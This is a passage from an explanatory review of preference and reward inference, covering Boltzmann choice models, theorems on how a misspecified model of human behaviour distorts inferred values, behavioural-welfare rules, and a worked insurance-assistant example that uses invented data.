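A good benchmark would show this model's error, because 47% is far from 60%. A model with a separate β for each pair would match all three rates, but it would do so equally well with values of 2, 1 and 0 or of 100, 1 and 0. If it also allowed defaults, it could match the rates with C as the best answer. Better prediction would remove the evidence of a problem, but the learner still wouldn't know how good the answers are.

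Xing looked for signs of such distortion in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. In a Boltzmann model, the log-odds around any cycle of comparisons must add up to zero. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, patterns that violate this rule made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the p-value rose to 0.06. Pooling votes from different people and questions can also produce such patterns, so limited attention is only one possible explanation.

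The misfit raised log loss by only 0.0034 bits per vote. An analyst who compared models by average log loss could easily overlook it, and the size of the increase does not measure how far the scores are from what people value.

Response times can supply some of the missing information. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the correct answers. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but almost none about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But this was a perception task, and when people compare written answers, they could also respond slowly because the answers are long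 or because they are taking more care.

### What a false Boltzmann model recovers

A developer may fit a Boltzmann model to choices that don't follow it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with enough data, the fitted scores converge to those whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from using the predicted rates instead of the real ones, and weight each pair by how often it appears in the data.

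The inferred values can therefore depend on which comparisons the developer collects. In Xing's example, if people compared A with B three times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted model would rank A above B, even though nobody's preferences or attention had changed.

Pukdee and colleagues also show when the Boltzmann model is appropriate. One sufficient condition is that, for a given question, the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The correct score is then

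r = log(p₊ / p₋)

This condition can fail if, for example, someone writes each preferred answer by editing the rejected one. But the formula also shows how a correct model can learn something other than people's values. If a developer takes every "preferred" answer from one language model and every "rejected" answer from another, the score measures how much more likely the first model is to produce an answer than the second model is. The Boltzmann model would predict such data perfectly, whether or not people like the answers.

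Pukdee and colleagues tested their result on two simulated datasets. One followed a Boltzmann model and the other did not, but they designed both to have the same best-fitting scores. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first dataset and 6.6 in the second. The error in the recovered scores was no larger in the second (0.073, compared with 0.098 in the first). So a model can predict worse and still recover the intended scores, although they built the second dataset to make this possible.

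### Which choices should count?

Economists face a similar problem when they ask whether a policy makes people better off. If people choose inconsistently or make mistakes, someone has to decide which of their choices to respect.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to buy only small bags. Because they always finish the bags, the pantry orders larger ones, and they end up eating far more than they want to. The pantry has predicted their eating correctly but inferred the wrong preferences. More data on what they eat would improve the predictions without correcting that error. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that algorithms trained on behaviour fail to reflect preferences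 when psychological biases affect people's decisions.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a rule that, roughly, ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions, this ranking contains no cycles. As Bernheim explains in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the approach defines welfare by choice itself, so it requires no unverifiable assumptions about the objectives behind a choice.

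If the person always takes the lottery ticket over a sure 3 dollars, the rule ranks the ticket higher and so favours paying for it, whether or not they misjudge the odds. But if they switch to the 3 dollars when the seller points out that 99 tickets in 100 win nothing, the rule ranks neither option above the other. It also can't rank the large and small bags of Doritos if the owner chooses small ones in the shop and large ones at home.

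Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements, so an economist could restore a ranking by excluding some choices, such as those made after a misleading description. Deciding what to exclude requires judging which choices are mistakes, and that judgment is much like Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

Random errors are also a problem. Taken literally, the rule could not rank a sure 3 above a sure 2 for anyone who mistakenly chose the 2 even once, as some of the CPC15 students did. A preference learner would need to combine the rule with a model of such errors.

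*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) compares several approaches by what they assume about mistakes. It defines a mistake as the difference between a person's actual choice and the one they would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. Taking choices at face value assumes this difference is close to zero. Nudging, such as enrolling employees in a savings plan by default, assumes most people err in the same direction. Recommender systems usually assume errors average out across similar people and situations.

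Their standard is the choice a person makes after careful thought, which they call reflective equilibrium. This choice can differ from person to person. When employees discussed their retirement savings with an adviser in an early trial, 28% increased their contributions immediately, 56% chose to wait until their next pay rise, and 16% chose no increase.

Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing for reflective equilibrium by giving a random sample of people more information and suggestions. Those who have already reached it should be less likely to change their choices. For example, a developer could tell some buyers that the ticket returns 1 dollar on average. If they still value it at 5.50 dollars, that suggests they care about small chances. If they now value it at about 1 dollar, they had probably misjudged the odds.

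Even this test depends on how the developer presents the information. Buyers who are shown a series of simulated draws may underweight rare events, as people who learn odds from experience often do. Their valuation could then fall because one misjudgement had replaced another. An explanation could also pressure people to give the answer that sounds sensible, so the developer has to assume that it corrects their beliefs without changing what they want.

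## How errors in a choice model carry over to inferred values

Even if a person's choices would reveal their values under the right model, a preference learner will almost always have to use a slightly wrong one. It matters a great deal whether slightly wrong models lead to slightly wrong values or completely wrong ones. Hong and colleagues proved one theorem supporting each possibility.

They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, and the error in values by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters. To rule out non-identifiability, they assume that a learner with the correct model would recover the true parameters exactly.

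### A small model error that ruins the inference

The negative theorem applies to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. Take any assumed model and any set of observed actions. There is always a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose true values are far from the inferred ones. The gap can be at least half the width of the allowed range. (The paper states a larger error, which is impossible when the inferred value lies in the middle of the range.)

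In the paper's example, a person picks a number *a* between 0 and 1, and gets the reward

r = a^θ (1 − a)^(1 − θ)

Small numbers are worth more when θ is near 0, and large numbers when it is near 1. The learner assumes a Boltzmann model with a β of 1, sees the person pick 1, and infers that θ is near 1. But this person's θ is near 0, and they are a billion times likelier to pick a number in a tiny region around 1 than the model predicts.

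If that region is a trillionth wide, the person picks from it about 6 times in 10,000, and the divergence from the Boltzmann model is about 0.01. A learner that modeled the quirk would treat the choice of 1 as overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0.

Hong and colleagues don't expect this to happen in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the choices the learner observes. The example also relies on a single choice that the person rarely makes. If the learner saw thousands of typical choices, the rare ones would hardly affect its estimate.

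### When small errors stay small

The positive theorem concerns the average over datasets that the person might produce:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ̃ is the inferred value and θ\* is the true one. D is the divergence between the person and the model at the true values, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.05, the expected squared error is at most 0.2, so the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.45. Halving D lowers the limit on the root-mean-square error to about 0.32.

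The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of a choice's probability, plotted against θ, to bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. Such a curve has at most one peak and no flat stretches, so a small change in its height can't move the peak very far.

For example, suppose someone takes an option with probability p, and the log-odds are 2θ. The curve then bends by 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the person is equally likely to take or leave the option, 0.5 when the odds are about 85 to 15, and 0.04 when they are 99 to 1. When c is 0.04, the limit on the squared error rises from 0.2 to 2.5. If a person nearly always takes the same option, their choices show which option they prefer but little about how strongly they prefer it.

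Hong and colleagues argue that the condition is often natural. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. But they also found a simple case where the condition fails. In a grid of nine cells, going up from the centre is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, so the probability of going up dips between 4 and 6. A learner that sees the person go up can't tell a θ of 2 from a θ of 8, and a slight change in the choice model could move the learner's best guess from one to the other.

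### True values and fitted values

The theorem doesn't quite support choosing a model by its benchmark score. D compares the model with the person when the model's parameters are set to the person's true values, whereas a benchmark compares them after the analyst has fitted the parameters. If wrong values offset the model's error, the analyst will infer those values and the model will still score well.

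With unlimited data, a short argument makes the difference explicit. The learner moves from θ\* to θ̃ because this lowers its log loss. If the log-loss curve bends by at least c, the size of the drop limits how far the learner can have moved:

‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (D at the true values − D at the fitted values)

This argument needs only the assumed model to be log-concave, which a developer can check. (The published proof requires the same of the person's real behaviour. It also drops a term on the grounds that it can't be negative, although it can.)

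In an invented example, a driver can pay a toll of 2, 3, 4 or 5 dollars to save ten minutes. The driver values a minute at 50 cents but perceives the ten minutes as only seven, and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with a β of 1 per dollar. One learner assumes that the driver perceives the full ten minutes. Another accounts for the misperception but wrongly assumes that the driver guesses in 20% of choices.

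| Assumed model | D at the true value | D after fitting | Inferred value of a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceives all ten minutes | 0.21 | 0 | 35 cents |
| Perceives seven minutes, guesses 20% of the time | 0.006 | 0.006 | 50 cents |

The first model predicts the driver's choices perfectly but underestimates the value of the driver's time by 30%. The second predicts slightly less accurately but estimates that value correctly. For the first model, c is about 15, so the theorem bounds the error at 17 cents, close to the actual error of 15 cents. An analyst who used the fitted divergence of 0 in the theorem would wrongly conclude that there was no error.

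### Simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues could measure D at the true values in their experiments because they set the rewards themselves.

In the first experiments, a simulated person moved around a small grid with lava, a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a more distant goal worth 3. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, and others cared too little about later rewards. The learner had to infer the value of the goal, and it assumed the person had neither bias. In all three layouts, the error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally and without sudden jumps.

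The theory is much less reassuring about these biases than the experiments are. Hong and colleagues proved that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor γ, which is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. But with five actions, a reward of 3 and a γ of 0.98, assuming 0.97 instead gives a limit of 500, which is far too high to guarantee anything useful.

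The next experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position. Simulated players who misjudged the power of the engines, or who had not finished learning the game, produced the same pattern as in the grid.

In the last experiment, ten people played a simplified version of the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human policy. The error in the inferred position fell as they moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play towards this network.

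This is encouraging, but the models in the experiment improved in an unusually convenient way, because each one mixed optimal play with the true choice model. A real improvement might correct one bias and leave another, as the better-predicting model does in the toll example. Each experiment also had only one unknown reward parameter, which leaves little room for errors in the choice model to be absorbed into the inferred values.

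### Which departures are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed unlimited data and asked exactly which departures from a model leave the inferred reward usable. Their stricter test requires the inferred reward to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true reward, while their looser test requires only that the two rewards have the same best behaviour.

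*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares three models. The optimal model assumes that people always take a best action. The Boltzmann model adds noise. The maximum causal entropy model assumes that people also value randomness, which makes them avoid plans that depend on getting every step right. The paper gives the example of a traveller who takes a slower direct train because they might miss a connection on the faster route.

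| Assumed model | Best behaviour is right if | Whole ranking is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | There is no departure | Not even then, except in trivial cases |
| Boltzmann | The person takes the best action most often in every situation | Only the noise level is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only the noise level is wrong |

(The condition for the Boltzmann model also requires that the person sometimes takes every action, though most learning algorithms could probably do without this.)

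A wrong noise level only rescales the rewards. If the learner assumes a β of 1 and the person's β is 2, every inferred reward is twice as large as it should be, but their order stays the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same rescaling. Overestimating β can still be harmful, as the earlier evidence suggests, because a learner with only a few choices has to weigh them against its prior beliefs, and β determines how much weight each choice gets.

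β must also be the same in every situation for the whole ranking to be right. In the large experiment on one-shot games, people seemed to choose more randomly when a game was harder. A Boltzmann learner that ignored this kind of variation could still find the best behaviour, but it might misjudge how much worse the alternatives are.

Choices with a systematic bias can fail even the looser test, because the best action may not be the most common one. In the invented example, paying a 4-dollar toll would gain the driver time worth 5 dollars, but the driver pays it only 38% of the time.

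### Discount rates and beliefs about the world

None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor. Suppose we add a loan to someone's rewards, so that they receive 90 now and pay back 100 one step later. If their discount factor γ is 0.90, the repayment is worth exactly 90 today, so the loan doesn't change their choices. A learner therefore can't infer from those choices whether their rewards include the loan.

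If the learner assumes a γ of 0.91, it will infer the same rewards with or without the loan, because the person behaves the same either way. But at 0.91 the loan is worth −1, and a loan of 9,000 with a repayment of 10,000 is worth −100. A large enough loan can outweigh everything else the person wants, so the learner must be badly wrong in at least one of the two cases. Judging the result by the person's own γ of 0.90 doesn't help, because the learner also can't detect loans that are worth zero at 0.91 but not at 0.90.

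The same thing happens when the learner is wrong about what the person's actions do. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The average reward for trying to go right is 1 if all three moves are worth 1, but also if the straight move is worth −1 and each diagonal move is worth 2, so the person behaves the same way in both cases. If the floor weren't slippery, going right would earn 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

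### How far off is the inferred reward?

The 2023 analysis can't distinguish a small mistake in the ranking from a complete reversal. At the time, Skalse and Abate expected two nearly equal discount factors to give similar rankings. They checked this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) by measuring the distance between reward functions with a metric called STARC.

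STARC first removes anything that can't affect how a reward function ranks behaviours, such as reward that is given and later taken back. It then scales both reward functions to the same size and takes half the distance between them. A result of 0 means that they rank all behaviours the same way, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means that they are roughly unrelated. A small distance guarantees that acting on one reward function loses little reward, as measured by the other.

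The results are worse under the new metric. No guarantee below 0.5 is possible if there is any error, however small, in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions. For any model whose probabilities change smoothly with the rewards, no guarantee below 1 is possible if the learner even slightly misjudges how often the person takes each action.

The result about misjudged action rates is less alarming when the preference it reverses is very weak. If someone barely prefers tea to coffee and chooses it 50.1% of the time, an error of 0.2 percentage points would reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that people are unlikely to have rewards so close to zero. But they also show that requiring a minimum reward size wouldn't solve the problem, because a reward function can be large and still consist almost entirely of rewards that later penalties cancel out.

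The 2024 analysis also shows that the Boltzmann model is safe if and only if the person behaves as a Boltzmann chooser with slightly different rewards would. The driver in the toll example behaves like a Boltzmann chooser who values a minute at 35 cents, so the damage depends on how far 35 cents is from 50 cents.

### Why the two groups disagree

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people should lead to better inferences, and Skalse and Abate see a serious challenge to inferring preferences from behaviour, but their theorems don't contradict each other.

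Hong and colleagues measure errors by squared distance and Skalse and Abate by STARC distance, which explains part of the difference in their results. If an option's true advantage is 5 and the learner infers 10, the squared error is 25, but the STARC distance is 0 because the ranking is right. If the true advantage is 0.01 and the learner infers −0.01, the squared error is 0.0004, but the STARC distance is 1 because the ranking is reversed. Skalse and Abate object to squared distance for this reason. They also point out that real data rarely single out one reward function, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when log-concavity holds.

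The range of possible rewards matters more, I think it is fair to say, than the choice of metric.

Skalse and Abate allow any reward for any step, so an enormous loan is always possible. In the grid experiments, the learner was given every reward except the value of the goal, so a wrong discount factor could make it misestimate that value but couldn't lead it to infer loans. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold when the possible rewards are restricted to a set that still includes the true one.

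Skalse and Abate also ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, so one counterexample rules it out. Hong and colleagues' positive theorem concerns the average over datasets. A learner could therefore do well for most people even though no guarantee covers everyone, and Skalse and Abate suggest studying that case with a probability distribution over reward functions.

### Work since 2024

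Later papers mostly narrow the problem or look for other data. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that a reward close to the person's true one explains their behaviour. It proves that the learned reward then carries over to new environments about as well as that close reward does, apart from the usual estimation error. This assumption is much like Skalse and Abate's condition for safety, so the result helps only when the person's biases resemble a small change in what they want.

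*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates errors in the assumed decision model from errors in estimating it. Its guarantees cover the estimation errors. If the decision model itself is wrong, the method still estimates a well-defined reward, but that reward may differ from the person's own. In the toll example, more data would make the first learner's estimate of 35 cents more precise but would not correct it.

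*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups' work as evidence that inference can be brittle. It proposes collecting behaviour in tasks where the rewards are known and training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Developers could then measure errors in the inferred rewards, at least in those tasks, instead of relying on how well a fitted model predicts choices.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate list prospect theory and hyperbolic discounting (discounting the near future especially steeply) as topics for further work. The paper's exact conditions therefore don't cover several of the models that describe people best.

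## Choosing an observation model for a preference learner

Developers can test an observation model by checking what rewards it recovers or how well it lets a learner help people, even when no theorem covers the model. The main studies of this kind date from 2019 to 2022, and newer work mostly extends them.

### Robots that allow for caution

In the 2020 paper *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, people and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. A robot that modeled its partner as noisily rational therefore predicted the unstable tower.

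Ten people practised ten times, then built one tower with this robot and one with a robot that assumed CPT. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. They finished sooner with the CPT robot, and its arm travelled a shorter distance because it got in their way less. Both differences were statistically significant.

CPT also predicted the choices of 50 online participants far better, but the researchers scored each model on the same choices they had fitted it to. That favors CPT, which can match almost any split, whereas a Boltzmann model based on expected points can never give the stable tower more than a 50% chance of being chosen. The time saved is better evidence for CPT, but expected utility with a square-root utility function would also have predicted the stable tower (4.5 against 2.0), and the study didn't test it. The researchers also gave the robots each tower's point value, so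 the robots didn't have to infer what people valued.

### The best predictor recovered almost no reward

Shah and colleagues tested inferred rewards directly in 2019. Their simulated people moved around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Each type also had a noisy version. The researchers scored a learner by the share of the maximum reward that an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

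Averaged over all types, a learner that assumed perfect planning scored 67%, and one that assumed Boltzmann choice scored 80%. A learner that worked out how people plan scored 90% when it had 7,000 examples with known rewards, and 86% when it had no known rewards but started by assuming that people plan well.

The researchers also measured how well each method predicted moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. These are the results for simulated people who planned perfectly:

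| Method | Moves predicted in new grids | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learns planning and rewards together, with no starting assumption | 72% | 3% |
| The same, starting from good planning | 64% | 89% |
| Learns planning from known rewards | 62% | 87% |
| Assumes perfect planning | 61% | 87% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choice | 60% | 74% |
| Calculates plans exactly instead of with a neural network | 26% | 98% |

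The method that predicted moves best recovered almost none of the reward. Nothing tied its network's reward numbers to what the person wanted, so it could, for example, have learned to treat low numbers as attractive. That would predict moves well but mislead anyone who used the numbers as rewards. The exact method recovered nearly all of the reward, even though it predicted moves worst. Its low accuracy is less surprising, because several moves are often equally good. The method was also fragile, and its score fell from 98% to 9% when the simulated people chose noisily.

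### When a bias helps the learner

A perfectly rational person may act the same way under many different values, so a learner can infer little from their choices. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four, and the learner's log loss was 1.383, hardly better than the 1.386 from guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, and this difference in behaviour cut the log loss to 0.690.

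In small random environments, nearly every bias tested, at some strength, made behaviour reveal more about preferences than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was a version of prospect theory's value function.

These gains require the learner to model the bias. When it assumed Boltzmann choice instead, its conclusions could be worse than the prior it started with. Modelling the right type of bias was often enough, even at the wrong strength. The study simulated one bias at a time, but real people have several.

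Two related studies tested other mistaken assumptions:

- **The person has finished learning.** Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who were still learning a task. A learner that assumed fixed behaviour started with a 4% belief in the true reward and barely improved on it after 181 demonstrations. Models with roughly the right learning process did much better. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) continues this work with weaker assumptions about how people learn.
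- **The person saw every option.** Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging. In simulations, such mistakes often left the robot's best action unchanged, but the worst ones led it to believe the opposite of the truth.

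### What people judge when they compare two paths

Many systems learn from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. They usually assume that people prefer the stretch with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far each stretch falls short of the best possible behaviour, which they call regret. Without randomness, it is

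regret = V(start) − [rewards along the way + V(end)]

where V is the most reward that someone could still earn from that point.

Suppose that each step has a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away. Taking two steps towards the goal and taking two steps away from it both give a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. But the regret is 0 for the first path and 4 for the second, so a Boltzmann model based on regret, with a β of 1, predicts a 98% chance of choosing the first.

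Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned a delivery game. The regret model had a log loss of 0.57 on held-out comparisons, against 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. It also led to near-optimal play more often when the learner had between 18 and 90 comparisons. With 181 or more, both models always led to near-optimal play. The total-reward model had some advantage, because the researchers had collected extra comparisons specifically to improve its results.

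In this case, the better predictor also recovered better rewards. One reason to expect this is that comparisons based on regret can reveal errors that don't affect comparisons of total reward. For example, if the learner adds 2 to the reward for every step, each step earns 1 instead of costing 1, and the best plan is to never reach the goal. Comparing the total rewards of equally long paths can't reveal this mistake, because both totals rise by the same amount, but regret changes when the best plan changes. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. However, their model assumes that people can recognise good play, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task.

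Developers can also change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to judge either total reward or regret. Both trainings made answers fit the intended model better. Training in regret also improved the learned rewards, but training in total reward led to comparatively poor ones. When people trained on one game and then judged another, only the training in total reward carried over, perhaps because regret is more tiring to work out.

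*AssistanceZero* (2025) judges models of people by the assistants they help to train. In its building game, the assistant must work out what structure a person wants and help build it. The researchers trained each assistant with one simulated person and tested it with others. The best assistants were generally trained with models that combined planning with imitation of recorded play. With an assistant trained to infer the goal, a simulated person needed 179 actions instead of 245. This measure is close to what a developer cares about, although simulated people may share the developer's mistaken assumptions.

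### A procedure for choosing

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. State what the inferred values are for.
2. List models that contain a term for the person's values, including a very simple one.
3. Compare them on held-out choices and on choices of a different kind.
4. Use a black-box predictor to measure how much predictable behaviour they miss.
5. Simulate people with known values and check that each model recovers those values.
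6. Compare the inferred values with evidence other than choices.
7. Decide openly which departures from standard theory count as preferences and which as errors.
8. Keep every model that the data can't rule out, and take care where they disagree.

The simulations in step 5 are also worth running before collecting any data, while the developer can still change the questions.

### An assistant that learns from 200 choices

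Suppose an assistant will advise someone on insurance and can first ask them to make 200 choices between gambles. The data and results in this example are invented. The assistant needs to know the highest premium it should accept to cover a 5% chance of losing $1,000, which is an average loss of $50.

The candidates are Boltzmann models based on expected value, expected utility and CPT, plus a version of CPT whose noise depends on how difficult the comparison is.

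**Choosing the questions.** Many gambles can't distinguish between these theories. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) simulated people who follow prospect theory, and in 89.5% of the question designs it tried, their choices looked consistent with expected utility. The options were often too far apart in value for the difference to show. Cueva found that cross-validation often fails to identify expected utility when payoffs cover a narrow range, or probability weighting when probabilities cover a narrow range. The developer therefore varies payoffs and probabilities widely and includes many choices between options of similar value.

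Close decisions also give more precise estimates. Suppose the log-odds that a person buys insurance rise by 0.03 for every dollar the price falls below their limit, the most they would willingly pay, and the developer knows this rate. Then 40 questions priced near the limit estimate that limit with a standard error of about $11. If the prices are so far from the limit that the person gives the same answer 95% of the time, the standard error is about $24.

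The developer uses 140 ordinary gambles, repeats 20 of them later with the options swapped, and adds 40 insurance decisions.

The developer compares the models' predictions using cross-validation on the 160 ordinary choices, keeping each repeated question in the same part of the data as its original. The insurance decisions serve as a separate test.

| Model | Fitted parameters | Log loss, ordinary gambles | Log loss, insurance | Highest premium |
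|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 0.61 | 0.66 | $50 |
| Expected utility | 2 | 0.57 | 0.62 | $60 |
| CPT | 4 | 0.51 | 0.53 | $111 |
| CPT with varying noise | 5 | 0.49 | 0.51 | $108 |
| Black-box predictor | – | 0.48 | 0.52 | – |

If the difference between two models' log losses has a standard deviation of 0.3 from choice to choice, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.024 on the ordinary gambles and 0.047 on insurance. CPT's lead over expected utility is probably real, but 200 choices are too few to tell which of the two versions of CPT predicts better.

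The repeated questions let us estimate the best achievable score. The person gave the same answer on 14 of the 20 repeats. If they chose independently each time, that rate implies a minimum log loss between 0.42 and 0.48, depending on how evenly the difficulty is spread across questions. The estimate is crude with only 20 repeats, but it suggests that the black-box predictor doesn't capture much that CPT misses.

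**Testing recovery.** The developer simulates 500 people of each kind, gives them the same 200 questions, and measures the average error in the inferred premium:

| Simulated people follow | Learner assumes expected utility | Learner assumes CPT | Learner assumes CPT with varying noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $4 | $9 | $10 |
| CPT | $48 | $12 | $13 |
| CPT with varying noise | $49 | $21 | $14 |

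CPT's extra parameters reduce accuracy by $5 when they aren't needed and improve it by $36 when they are, so they are worth including. Letting noise vary reduces accuracy by only $1 when noise is constant and improves it by $7 when noise does vary, so it is also reasonable to keep.

The developer should test how well the learner recovers the quantity that the assistant will use, because some parameters are much harder to recover than others. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) simulated investors 100 times, and its 95% intervals contained the true transaction cost in every simulation but the true risk aversion in none. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), the overall correlation between true and recovered parameters was only 0.63 for a seven-parameter model, and recovery was less accurate for some parameters than others.

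Loss aversion illustrates the problem. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) points out that gambles with only losses can't separate loss aversion from the noise parameter, because the loss-aversion coefficient multiplies every value. That doesn't matter for this insurance decision, because the premium and the damage are both losses, so the coefficient cancels when they are compared. For advice on investments, the developer would need gambles that mix gains and losses.

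**Preference or error?** The fitted CPT model gives a limit of $111 because money has almost constant value in it and γ is 0.69, so a 5% chance counts as 11%. As with the lottery ticket, we can't tell from the choices whether the person cares especially about small risks, in which case $111 is the right limit, or misjudges the odds, in which case the right limit is $50.

*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) attributes probability weighting to people's limited precision in representing probabilities. If that is right, much of the weighting is misperception, but the paper's tests on prices and choices can't settle whether it is.

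The developer can ask the person directly. If losing $1,000 would mean missing the rent, a high premium may be sensible even if the person judges the odds correctly. The assistant could also explain that the policy pays out $50 on average and ask for a new limit on the premium. If the person says $70, the assistant can use that figure, with the same caution about pressure as in the ticket example.

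Another option is to give suspected errors less weight. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β for comparisons in which a bias is likely. The developer still has to decide what counts as a bias.

**Acting on several models.** Until the person has answered these questions, the assistant can keep every reading. Under all of them, buying is better if the price is below $50 and refusing is better if it is above $111. Between those prices the readings disagree, so the assistant should explain the odds and ask the person.

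### When the extra parameters matter

A simple test is whether a richer model would change the assistant's advice. With the same γ of 0.69, a 40% risk counts as 39%, so CPT would lower the highest premium for that risk only from $400 to about $392, and the plain Boltzmann model is good enough. It also works well when one option is clearly better. In the driving survey from *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, people chose the better option 93% of the time when the expected rewards were far apart.

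CPT is more useful when outcomes are rare and the options are close. In the same survey, drivers approaching a yellow light chose whether to stop. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, CPT and the noisily rational model fitted about equally well. When the chance was 5%, accelerating was better on average, but most people still stopped, and only CPT fitted their choices.

Context-dependent models matter most when people choose from changing menus. Under the Boltzmann rule, adding a third insurance plan leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. If those odds do change, the developer needs a context-dependent model. The model in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) adjusts each option's value for every other option on the menu. With 20 options, that can mean 380 adjustments, far too many to learn from one person's 200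 choices. *DeepHalo* (2026) lets developers limit the complexity of these interactions. For one person, it is more realistic to fit a single parameter that links noise to the difficulty of the choice.

### Signs of a wrong model

Several patterns should make a developer reconsider the model:

- The inferred values depend on which choices the developer uses. For example, ordinary gambles imply a premium of $60 and insurance decisions imply $110.
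- People repeat their answers much more often than the model predicts. If it gives the likelier option 70% every time, it predicts matching answers 58% of the time. A person who matches 90% of the time probably has a preference, or a habit, that the model treats as noise.
- Early and late choices imply different values, which may mean that the person is still learning.
- New data keep moving the estimate outside its earlier margin of error.
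- The person keeps overruling the assistant in the same direction, for instance by always choosing the cheaper policy.
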